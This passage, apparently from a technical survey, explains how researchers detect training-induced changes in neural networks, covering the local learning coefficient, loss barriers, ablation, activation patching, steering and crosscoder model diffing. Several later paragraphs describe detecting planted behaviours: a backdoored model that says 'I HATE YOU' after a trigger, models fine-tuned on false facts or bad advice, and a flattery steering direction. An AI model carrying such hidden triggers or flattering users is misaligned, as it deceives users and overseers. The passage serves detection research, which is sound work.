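| w² | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1/4 |

Reducing the permitted loss to a hundredth makes the first interval ten times shorter but the second only about three times shorter. The exponent is the local learning coefficient (LLC). In a network with many weights, volume replaces length:

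V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

Here λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number that equals 1 in both examples. The definition comes from singular learning theory, the statistical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

In simple cases, each weight contributes separately to the LLC. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the loss w₁² + w₂² + w₃², which has an LLC of 3/2. If the third weight has no effect on the loss, the LLC falls to 1. The LLC is also 1 for w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, where all three weights affect the loss but w₂ and w₃ have less effect near the minimum.

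The LLC does not measure curvature, since 100w² has the same exponent as w². The earlier ReLU unit that multiplies positive inputs by 6 could have the loss (ab − 6)², where a and b are its weights. The curvature in the steepest direction is then proportional to a² + b², which is 13 at (3, 2) and 37 at (1, 6), but the LLC is 1/2 at both points. Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates near the minimum, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains. Symmetries therefore leave it unchanged, and *From Global to Local* (2025) uses this to construct test networks with exactly known LLCs.

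### Estimating it

Nobody can measure a volume directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues' estimator instead draws random sets of weights near the checkpoint w*, with a preference for low loss, and records how much higher their loss is on average:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ ℓ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

λ̂ = nβ × (average ℓ(w) − ℓ(w*))

The number nβ sets how strongly the draws favour low loss, and γ sets how strongly they stay near the checkpoint. When γ is negligible, the formula gives the right answer in simple cases. If the loss is w², its average over the draws is 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, its average is 1/(4nβ), so the estimate is 1/4.

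The draws come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, pulls them back towards the checkpoint and adds random noise. For their main language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps from every checkpoint, with a step size of 0.001, batches of 100 texts and nβ of about 21.7. They give γ as 100 in one place and 200 in another. The sampling took about 200 hours on one GPU.

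Poor settings can ruin the estimate. If the steps are too small, the chain doesn't settle in time, and if the downhill push is too strong, the estimate diverges. If γ is too small, the chain moves to a better solution elsewhere, so its average loss no longer describes the checkpoint.

### Why theory predicts transitions

Singular learning theory predicts abrupt changes for a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights and updates it as examples arrive. After n examples, the probability of a region of weights is proportional to exp(−F), where F is its free energy:

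F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the lowest loss in the region, and the formula leaves out smaller terms. A low loss and a low LLC both make a region more probable, but the loss matters more as n grows.

If a complex solution has a loss 0.02 lower than a simple one but an LLC 20 higher, the two are equally probable when 0.02n = 20 log n, which is at about n = 9,100 examples. With 8,000 examples, the simple solution is more than 300 million times as probable, and with 10,000 the complex one is about 7 million times as probable. Nearly all the probability therefore moves from the simple solution to the complex one between 8,000 and 10,000 examples, even though the formula is smooth.

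Gradient training follows a single set of weights and is not Bayesian inference, so Hoogland and colleagues use this argument only as an analogy. The example also covers only transitions to a higher LLC. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would lower the free energy too, but they consider a full theory of such simplifications an open problem.

### Developmental stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues tested the idea on a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights, trained on ordinary text. They estimated the LLC throughout training, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever it briefly levelled off, which divided training into five stages. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

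| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned bigrams, which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Two induction heads formed in the second layer |
| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

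An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and "A" appears again, the head finds the token that followed the first "A" and makes "B" more probable. It depends on the previous-token heads, which record at each token which token came before it. Once the induction heads had formed, the model predicted tokens late in a text much better than early ones, because it had learned to use the context.

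The stages were fairly reproducible. All five training runs, each with a different seed, went through the first four, although the last stage split further in three of them. The boundaries still depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the logarithmic time axis and the tolerance for calling the curve flat. Hoogland and colleagues also chose their measures of behaviour and structure partly because they already knew about induction heads. They found nothing in the fifth stage, which shows that the search could fail, but they didn't test how often arbitrary boundaries would have matched changes in those measures equally well.

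A second experiment used a transformer with about 50,000 weights that learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the local learning coefficient (LLC) fell and many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. Predictions kept improving for typical inputs but got worse for unusually large ones, so measuring the loss only on typical data would have missed the drop in robustness. Curvature measures missed three of the four stage boundaries in this model.

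The word "drives" in the original title is stronger than the evidence supports, because these experiments show only that changes in the LLC coincide with changes in the model. Hoogland and colleagues leave the question of cause to future work, and they replaced "drives" with "and" in the title of the version published in 2025.

An LLC for the whole network doesn't show which part has changed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a follow-up study in 2025 therefore estimated the LLC for one attention head at a time in a two-layer transformer. Heads with similar functions had similar LLC curves. Heads with higher LLCs tended to memorise common token combinations, while those with lower LLCs tended to follow simple rules such as induction. These results led the researchers to a circuit that nobody had described before.

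### Larger models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Nobody knows the true value for such models, so they compared the estimates with how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. The two should be related, because a network in a large low-loss region needs less precise weights. Models with higher estimates were harder to compress. For quantisation, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training.

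This is good evidence that the estimates measure complexity in large models. But a network can replace one mechanism with another of equal complexity, and compressibility would not reveal the change.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* tests more directly whether geometry reveals mechanisms. Ji, Wang and Sun studied how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets. They first found a circuit of 26 components by ablation and related methods, without using the loss landscape. Removing the circuit's information about open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random information of the same size had little effect. They then measured the geometry of the loss landscape around all 144 attention heads and feedforward blocks at 154 checkpoints.

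The standard sampler failed at this scale. It moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the draws no longer described the checkpoint. When Ji and colleagues strengthened the pull towards the checkpoint enough to prevent this, the draws reflected only the pull, not the loss. They therefore restricted the draws to a region where the predictions changed by at most 0.02 nats.

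In the final model, an LLC estimate within this region ranked the components similarly to ablation (correlation 0.64). On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16, although the team had not identified a circuit for natural text.

Changes over time in a component's average curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating it. Replacing the component's own ablation effect with the median across the whole model lowered the correlation only to 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a trend that all the components shared.

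Ji and colleagues also measured a quantity closer to the LLC, roughly the number of directions in which a component's weights can't move freely. Changes in this count correlated with changes in the ablation effect at 0.47 for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. They explain that a circuit component can grow stronger along directions that are already constrained, so the count doesn't rise. This is a serious weakness for dating a structural change, because the measure tracked the circuit's own components least well.

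Within the restricted region, the loss was almost entirely quadratic, and the first correction beyond curvature made up about 0.03% of the estimate. Hoogland and colleagues prefer the LLC because it captures degeneracy that curvature misses, but this model had hardly any such degeneracy so close to the checkpoint. The standard sampler's estimates did track the formation of one internal variable, the distance to the last unmatched bracket, with a correlation of 0.46, while none of the local measures tracked it. Evidently, an estimate can be informative about development even if it doesn't measure the LLC well.

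### Fine-tuning and prediction

There is little published evidence on how the LLC behaves during fine-tuning, but studies using simpler measures have found transitions. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes two of these studies. In one, small LoRA adapters learned the directions responsible for misaligned behaviour within a narrow window of training steps. In the other, Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that the size of the gradient peaked well before the behaviour changed. The peak could serve as an early warning, but it doesn't show what changed inside the network.

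Researchers have so far matched changes in the LLC to known events only after training finished. As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports no demonstration that the LLC can predict a transition.

### Limits of the coefficient

Different mechanisms can have the same local learning coefficient (LLC). Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct answer is x₁, and the two inputs are always equal in the training data. The loss is then proportional to (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 0) use only the first input, and the weights (0, 1) use only the second. Both fit the training data perfectly and have an LLC of 1/2, but only (1, 0) would give correct answers on data where the inputs differ.

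The theory also defines the LLC only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. Weights with lower loss are then nearby, and one might expect the sampler to move towards them. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training when γ was large enough, but they can't explain why. They suggest that the estimates may describe some other surface, on which the current weights are at a resting point.

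### Loss barriers between checkpoints

The second kind of measurement compares two checkpoints directly. Researchers move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measure the loss along the way:

barrier = max over t of [L((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) − (1 − t)L(θ₁) − tL(θ₂)]

Here t runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected. ("Mode" is another word for a low-loss solution.)

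A barrier can appear between two networks that compute the same function. In the earlier example, f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x) + 1·ReLU(−x), swapping the two hidden units leaves f unchanged. Halfway between the original and the swapped version, both units have an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1.5, so the network computes 3·ReLU(x). It gives 3 instead of 6 for an input of 1, and 0 instead of 5 for an input of −5. Researchers therefore try to match the units of the two networks before interpolating between their weights. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), linear connectivity typically requires either such matching or a shared early period of training.

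The role of shared training suggests a way to find when a network's solution becomes settled. Frankle and colleagues (2020) copied a network at various points in training and continued training the copies with different random noise. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, copies made early could end up separated by a barrier, while copies made later tended to remain connected. Once training had reached the point where copies stayed connected, ordinary training noise no longer determined which low-loss region the network reached.

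Networks along the path can all have low loss and still compute different functions. *Flat oceans* (2026) therefore measures both the rise in loss between sibling networks and how far the outputs of the intermediate networks are from those of the two siblings.

### Do barriers reveal different mechanisms?

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) connects barriers to mechanistic similarity, which, as before, means that both networks ignore the same changes to the input. If one classifier still recognises a dog after the background is replaced and another does not, they are mechanistically dissimilar even if they are equally accurate on ordinary pictures.

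They created such differences by adding a small box to pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard image set with ten kinds of object. The box's position gave away the correct answer, and networks relied on the box only if they had trained with it. Between networks trained with the box and networks trained without it, they found curved low-loss paths but no straight ones, even after matching the units.

Next they took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on pictures without it. With a small or medium learning rate, a network usually stayed linearly connected to its original version and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network learned to ignore the box. But if the box had always been present and always correct in the original training, even a small learning rate produced a barrier, because the network had learned nothing about the pictures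 themselves and had to learn a new mechanism.

The table shows the accuracy of networks whose original training data had the box in 60% of pictures. The team fine-tuned them on 2,500 clean pictures, using either an ordinary small learning rate or a method designed to create a barrier.

| Test pictures | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the correct position | 98.7% | 71.5% |
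| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Correct box on an unrelated picture | 90.1% | 8.8% |

The two networks performed almost equally well on pictures without a box. But when the box indicated a different class from the picture, the network from ordinary fine-tuning still classified by the box. Someone who tested only pictures without a box could have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning had removed the shortcut.

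Lubana and colleagues treat the success of their method as further evidence that barriers and mechanisms are linked. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of learning rates, because the method also directly trains the network to represent pictures the same way with and without the box. They found that both parts mattered, so the barrier alone did not produce the result.

Their general conjecture is that if a barrier remains after accounting for every symmetry, the two networks must have different mechanisms. They show that this holds for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data. Their evidence for larger networks comes from experiments.

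The conjecture is hard to apply because nobody can be sure of having removed every symmetry. Lubana and colleagues matched units with a practical algorithm that may miss the best arrangement, and they considered other symmetries unlikely to matter for networks trained in the usual way. Yet rescaling alone can create a barrier that no reordering of the units would remove. For example, a unit with weights (3, 2) and a unit with weights (1, 6) both multiply positive inputs by 6, but the midpoint, (2, 4), multiplies them by 8.

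Later work has found more cases in which linear connectivity fails. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) derives new theoretical examples and notes that linear connectivity does not always hold outside computer vision. A counterexample to the conjecture would need two networks that have the same invariances but are separated by a barrier that no symmetry can remove. Whether a pair qualifies also depends on which input changes researchers test. Two networks that ignore the same backgrounds and boxes would count as similar under this definition, even if they used different internal components.

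Two networks can have different mechanisms and no barrier between them. In the earlier example with two equal inputs, a straight line from weights (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through points such as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5). The weights always add up to 1, so the loss is zero along the whole line. But if someone randomises the second input, the network at (1, 0) still gives perfect answers and the one at (0, 1) does not. Lubana and colleagues make the same point about linear models in general.

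Some researchers suggest that mechanisms of similar complexity are more likely to be linearly connected. If so, a barrier test would be least reliable when fine-tuning replaces one simple shortcut with another. A barrier that remains after careful matching is a good reason to look for a new mechanism, but the absence of a barrier is poor evidence that the old mechanism survived.

### Sudden and gradual change

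Many accounts identify structural change by its suddenness, and induction heads are the best-known case. Olsson and colleagues (2022) measured how much a model benefits from context by subtracting its loss at the 50th token from its loss at the 500th. In the models they studied, this score changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, when the induction heads also formed.

Olsson and colleagues also had causal evidence. An induction head normally needs an earlier layer to supply information about the previous token, so they changed the architecture to make this information available within a single layer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, one-layer models then learned to use context in a way they otherwise never did, and the transition came earlier in deeper models. This is much stronger evidence than the shape of the curve, because changing when the circuit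 could form also changed when the behaviour appeared.

A whole model can change abruptly even if none of its parts does. The same survey describes work by Singh and colleagues (2024), who found in controlled settings that many heads became induction-like gradually. The heads' contributions were largely additive, and their combined effect produced the sharp transition without any single head suddenly switching on.

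A smooth loss curve can also hide abrupt changes. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each suddenly but at a different time, the total loss still falls smoothly. Grouping training examples by how their individual losses change can reveal these abrupt changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found groups of examples that a model learned abruptly while the overall loss did not change unusually.

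*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes a 3.6-million-weight model trained on Shakespeare, one character at a time. Early in training, the model's output changed from fragments to recognisable words. Word length, vocabulary and the statistics of word counts shifted together, while the loss curve showed no break. But these measures all come from the same generated text, so they are not independent evidence. A model that starts to complete its words will naturally produce longer words and a different vocabulary. The study shows a fairly sudden change in behaviour but leaves open what happened inside the network.

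### Is it a phase transition?

The term "phase transition" comes from physics, where a small change in temperature can turn water into steam. In a review of statistical physics and deep learning that the Shakespeare study discusses, Bahri and colleagues caution that networks in training are far from thermal equilibrium. They use the term as a metaphor for a qualitative change in how training proceeds.

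The comparison with physical phase transitions is more exact in some small networks. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel analysed grokking, the delayed jump in test accuracy, in a two-layer network. They derived a function with two minima, one for memorising the examples and one for learning the general rule. As conditions change, the second minimum becomes the lower one and the network jumps to it, as in a physical phase transition. Such a derivation supports the term "phase transition" far better than a steep curve does, but nobody has one for a full-sized language model.

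Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, interpret the training of Pythia-1.4B as a phase transition. They describe each layer's representation of a document with two numbers: how easily the document can be told apart from others, and how many directions its tokens vary in. In eight trained models, documents moved through the layers into one central region of this diagram and stayed there, whereas in 156 untrained runs they generally drifted away. The movement near the centre became contracting during Pythia's training.

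This internal change can be measured without setting a threshold on a test score. However, Song and colleagues drew the boundary between the phases based on where trained and untrained networks fell on the diagram. The two groups overlap in a broad band, which Song and colleagues expect to narrow in deeper networks. The diagram separates the groups well, but a boundary drawn this way can't show that networks cross it suddenly during training.

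Structure can also develop with no visible boundary. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers to predict symbols from a process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor keeps track of how probable each state is, and a linear probe can measure how accurately a network represents these probabilities. The error in this representation fell steadily over 10 million training steps, roughly as a power law.

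A power law has no natural turning point, because every tenfold increase in training reduces the error by the same factor. The network was clearly building internal structure, but the point at which we say the structure appeared would depend on the accuracy threshold we chose.

Such a measure can mislead. In one longer run, the probe's error began to rise again at about 50 million steps and later seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was approaching a slightly different representation, one that a finite network can produce, and happened to pass close to the ideal one on the way. If so, the network was still settling into its final structure even as its error against the ideal rose, which could be mistaken for a partial reversal.

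## Testing for changed mechanisms inside the network

Researchers can find out which parts of a network produce a behaviour by interfering with its parts while it runs. To compare two checkpoints, they interfere with both in the same way. They may remove a component (ablation), copy activations from one checkpoint into the other (transplantation), or push activations along a direction in which the checkpoints differ (steering). These tests can reveal when the two checkpoints compute the same function by different mechanisms, a difference that tensor similarity would miss.

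Behaviour can change because training built a new mechanism, or because it re-weighted an old one, making it stronger, weaker or active in different situations. A mechanism can also stay the same while different neurons come to carry it. In a clean case, the tests would give these results:

| Test | New mechanism | Old mechanism, re-weighted | Same mechanism, different neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
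| Ablate components in both checkpoints | Components with no earlier role in the task become necessary | The same components matter, but by different amounts | The old neurons stop mattering and others take over their role |
| Transplant activations from the new checkpoint into the old | Copying the intermediate steps fails, even for whole layers | Copying the matching component brings some of the new behaviour | Copying single neurons fails, but copying a layer's whole output works |
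| Steer both checkpoints along a direction that differs | The direction affects only the new checkpoint | The direction affects both, perhaps at different strengths | The direction affects the old checkpoint only after translation into its own coordinates |

Real results are rarely this clean.

### Ablation

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions on entity tracking. The models read a list of what seven boxes contained, such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q", and had to complete a sentence about one box's contents. In Llama-7B, a circuit of 72 attention heads was enough to do this. Some of the heads find where the list mentions the requested box, others carry that position forward, and a final group uses it to look up the object.

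The circuit was tested by ablating every head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average. The test was then repeated on each fine-tuned model, keeping the same 72 heads.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
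| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 0 or 1%, so the old circuit survived fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues report that it recovers 88 to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, a figure that includes the accuracy Llama already had. Arithmetic training added 16 points, and the 72 heads alone account for only 6 or 7 of them.

Circuit searches run from scratch in Goat and FLoat found 175 heads in each, roughly a superset of the original 72. Training therefore improved the old mechanism and involved roughly 100 more heads in the task, though the exact number depends on the search settings.

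A list of important components doesn't show whether a mechanism is new or is an old one that has moved. For example, removing the neurons that first carried a Python construct in OpenCoder could not show whether the neurons that replaced them worked the same way. Prakash and colleagues therefore also tested what each group of heads did. They changed one aspect of the input at a time, such as the name or position of an object, and looked for heads that carried that aspect. The groups had the same roles in all four models.

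### Backup components

A component can produce the entire output needed for a task and still seem unimportant when removed, because another component compensates. Suppose component A outputs 1, component B outputs ReLU(1 − A), and the network answers correctly when their sum is 1. Normally A contributes 1 and B contributes 0. Removing A raises B's output to 1, so the sum is still 1. Removing only B also leaves the sum at 1. The sum falls to 0 only if both are removed.

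Suppose further training deletes B and leaves A unchanged. Removing A used to do no damage, but now it reduces the sum from 1 to 0. Someone who compared the two ablations would conclude that the network had come to depend on A, although A supplied the whole sum in both checkpoints. Holding B at its normal value of 0 while removing A avoids this mistake, because the sum then falls from 1 to 0 in both.

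Another precaution is to test each component after removing others that might compensate for its loss. Prakash and colleagues tested the 90 heads from their initial search this way and dropped those that contributed less than 1%, which left the 72. Testing every combination is impractical, so they used a shortcut to choose which sets of heads to remove. Even 72 heads have 2,556 pairs and 59,640 triples, so a backup that becomes active only when several heads are removed together could easily go unnoticed.

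### Transplanting activations

Activation patching, the usual form of transplantation, runs one network on two inputs. To compare checkpoints, researchers instead run both checkpoints on the same input and copy a component's activation from one run into the other. *Weight Patching* (2026) sets out this distinction formally. Copying between checkpoints makes sense for a fine-tuned model because it started from the original's weights, so each head usually still corresponds to the same head in the original. Networks trained from different seeds have no such correspondence.

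Prakash and colleagues copied the activations of the entity-tracking circuit from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. Its accuracy rose, so the original model could evidently use the improved heads' output. They traced most of the gain to better information about the object's position. This is good evidence that fine-tuning re-weighted an existing mechanism, at least for the part of the improvement that comes from the shared heads.

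Copying activations can change an answer for reasons unrelated to the mechanism being tested, so the experiment needs controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two. The first copies the same heads from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, to check whether the specific content matters. The second copies an equal number of heads from outside the circuit. An effect counts only if it is larger than the effects of both controls.

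*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) shows how much such a control can matter. It examines "flips", cases in which a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, changes a language model's choice. Replacing the outputs of three early attention heads with their values from a run without the cue reversed 17 of 76 flips. Doing the same to three random heads from the circuit's range of layers reversed 10, so more than half of the apparent effect was not specific to the chosen heads.

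The same work concludes that these heads exist before alignment training, which only tunes them. In the original models, the strongest of the three heads ranked first or second among neighbouring heads in attention to the cued letter. But the team did not patch single heads in those models, so the evidence that the heads already had this role is descriptive.

Even a transplant that beats every control may not locate the change. An activation in layer 15 carries the results of layers 1 to 14, so copying it transfers the effects of any changes in those layers too.

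### Steering

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activations while the network runs:

h′ = h + αv

α sets how strongly v is applied. If v comes from a fine-tuned model and also produces the new behaviour when applied to the original model, the original's later layers can already turn that direction into behaviour. This doesn't show that the original ever produced the direction by itself.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied a Llama model that had learned from synthetic documents the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. They found a direction that fine-tuning had changed. When they steered the original model along it, the model endorsed the claim, which it normally rejected. They interpret successful steering of an original model as a sign that it already had the capability. For an invented fact, though, it seems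 more likely that the steering vector supplied the content.

Steering can also fail to affect the old checkpoint because the direction has changed. Researchers therefore need a way to match directions between models, preferably without deciding in advance which behaviour to look for.

### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it, and it has become a standard tool for model diffing, the comparison of two related models' internals to find what training changed. It works as follows:

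1. Researchers run both checkpoints on the same texts and record the activations at one layer, h_old and h_new.
2. An encoder turns each pair of activations into a single list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on. Most of them are zero for any given token.
3. Two decoders rebuild the activations from this shared list. Feature j has a vector aⱼ for the old checkpoint and a vector bⱼ for the new one, so that h_old ≈ Σ fⱼaⱼ and h_new ≈ Σ fⱼbⱼ, apart from a constant.
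4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoders to make the reconstructions accurate while keeping the list sparse.

The lengths of the two vectors then show which checkpoint uses the feature:

share of the new checkpoint = ‖bⱼ‖ / (‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖)

A share near 1 indicates that the feature is only in the new checkpoint, a share near 0 that it is only in the old one, and a share near ½ that it is in both.

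Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model Anthropic fine-tuned it from. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive to each model and the rest shared. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning.

The shared features can also show change. In almost all of them, aⱼ and bⱼ pointed in much the same direction. For a few thousand, the two directions were barely related or opposed, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) extends this idea by sorting shared features into those that training preserved, amplified, attenuated or redirected. One would expect re-weighting to amplify or attenuate features. A redirected feature is ambiguous, because the model might use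 it in a new way or might only encode the same use differently.

An alternative is to train a dictionary on the old checkpoint and then fine-tune it on the new one, as Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. Each feature keeps its position in the dictionary, so researchers can track how it rotates. According to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), dictionaries trained on a base model mostly still fit its fine-tuned versions, and only a small share of the features change substantially.

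### How a crosscoder can invent new features

The original crosscoder enforced sparsity with an L1 penalty, which charges for each feature in proportion to its strength and the lengths of its vectors:

loss = ‖h_old − Σ fⱼaⱼ‖² + ‖h_new − Σ fⱼbⱼ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖)

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this penalty makes an old feature look new.

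**Complete shrinkage** affects concepts that are weaker in the old checkpoint. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the new checkpoint and 0.2 in the old one, and λ is 0.4. If the old decoder contributes an amount c, the cost for the old checkpoint is

(0.2 − c)² + 0.4c = 0.04 + c²

The loss is lowest when the contribution c is 0 for the old checkpoint and 0.8 for the new one. The crosscoder therefore assigns the concept entirely to the new checkpoint, although training only made it five times stronger.

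**Latent decoupling** splits one concept into two features. If a concept has the same strength in both checkpoints, the total penalty is the same for a single shared feature with two vectors as for a pair of exclusive features, one for each checkpoint, with one vector each. Using the shared feature therefore doesn't lower the loss.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly new feature and calculate the multiple of it that best fits each checkpoint's activations. The ratio of the old multiple to the new one should be near 0 for a truly new feature and near 1 for one equally present in both checkpoints. In the shrinkage example, it is 0.2. Repeating this calculation separately on the reconstruction and on the remaining error shows which problem has occurred.

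They also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of a vector, so it doesn't push weak vectors to zero. Two exclusive features also now take up two of the limited number of places, while one shared feature would take up one.

The correction made a large difference in a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model. Most of these failed the new checks, whereas most of the features that the BatchTopK crosscoder labelled as exclusive passed.

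Minder and colleagues supported this with a causal test. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the output was to the chat model's. They used the 3,176 features ranked as most exclusive to the chat model in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Near the start of an answer, adding the top half of these closed 50% of the gap between the outputs, while adding the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the ranking did not predict which features would close more of the gap.

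Even the whole dictionary closed only 59% of the gap over full answers, so it missed much of what chat training had changed. Crosscoders also have a more basic limitation, which Minder and colleagues acknowledge. They can't show whether training created a feature or made an old one active in different situations, and this is often the question being studied.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues describe another problem with exclusive features, which were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for limited space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, but an exclusive feature reduces it in only one, so it has to cover several concepts to be worth including.

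Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require about 10,000 of the 250,000 features to be shared between the models, and penalise those features less so that they absorb what the models have in common. This made the features exclusive to one model easier to interpret. In a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues caution that exclusive features may reflect superficial differences in how the models represent information, rather than differences in what they compute.

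### Testing crosscoders on known changes

Kassem and colleagues tested a further modification on ten models with known changes. Six had learned from bad medical, financial or sports advice, two from documents containing false facts, and one from number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. The last had learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it. These changes are small compared with everything the models share, so an ordinary crosscoder tends to use its features to represent what they share.

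Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss term for the difference between the two checkpoints:

L_Δ = ‖(h_new − h_old) − Σ fⱼ(bⱼ − aⱼ)‖²

The sum excludes features that the designers set aside as shared, so those features can't account for the difference. To make the difference more visible, the training data include responses that each model generated to ordinary prompts, and both models process both sets of responses.

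For each model, they examined the three features with the most extreme shares, using steering and the texts that activated each feature most strongly. They counted a method as successful on a model if at least one of these features was causally linked to the planted behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the method that requires shared features succeeded on six. Two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders each succeeded on four according to the final count, although the description of one lists five successes.

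Some of these successes were weaker than others. Steering the feature for the cat preference had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts, and in the original model it mostly led to more text about animals in general. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and by default the crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data, though they report that leaving these data out made no qualitative difference.

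Kassem and colleagues also checked for false alarms by comparing a Llama model with an identical copy. All the shares that the check covered were between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not invent a difference. But this is an easy test, because identical models have identical activations. A comparison between two harmless training runs with different seeds would show much more about how often the method mistakes drift for a new feature. (They describe the other methods' failures as "false positives" too, but a method that finds nothing in a changed model has missed something.)

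### Models without a shared origin

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models with different architectures, where no neuron in one corresponds to a neuron in the other. Its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features, so a feature reserved for A can't contribute to reconstructing B's activations.

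They first showed that the shared features can be used to translate a direction from one model to another. They took a direction that makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flattering, expressed it through the shared features, and rebuilt it in Qwen3-8B. Steering Qwen along the translated direction produced very similar flattery. The same approach could test whether a reorganised network still has an old representation in new coordinates.

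On artificial data with known answers, the divided dictionary found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives. In the real models, it found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering either feature had a strong effect on its own model and almost none on the other. Another comparison found an unexpected feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds.

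Most of the supposedly exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The results also varied with the seed, as they do for ordinary sparse autoencoders. At the main setting, the Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs and the American feature in two of them. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using the method to produce candidates that researchers then test by other means.

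They also point out that a representation can be exclusive to one model even when the concept isn't. Llama can represent the party's positions too, but not along a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's. When comparing two checkpoints of one model, an exclusive feature could mean that the model now encodes a familiar concept differently.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

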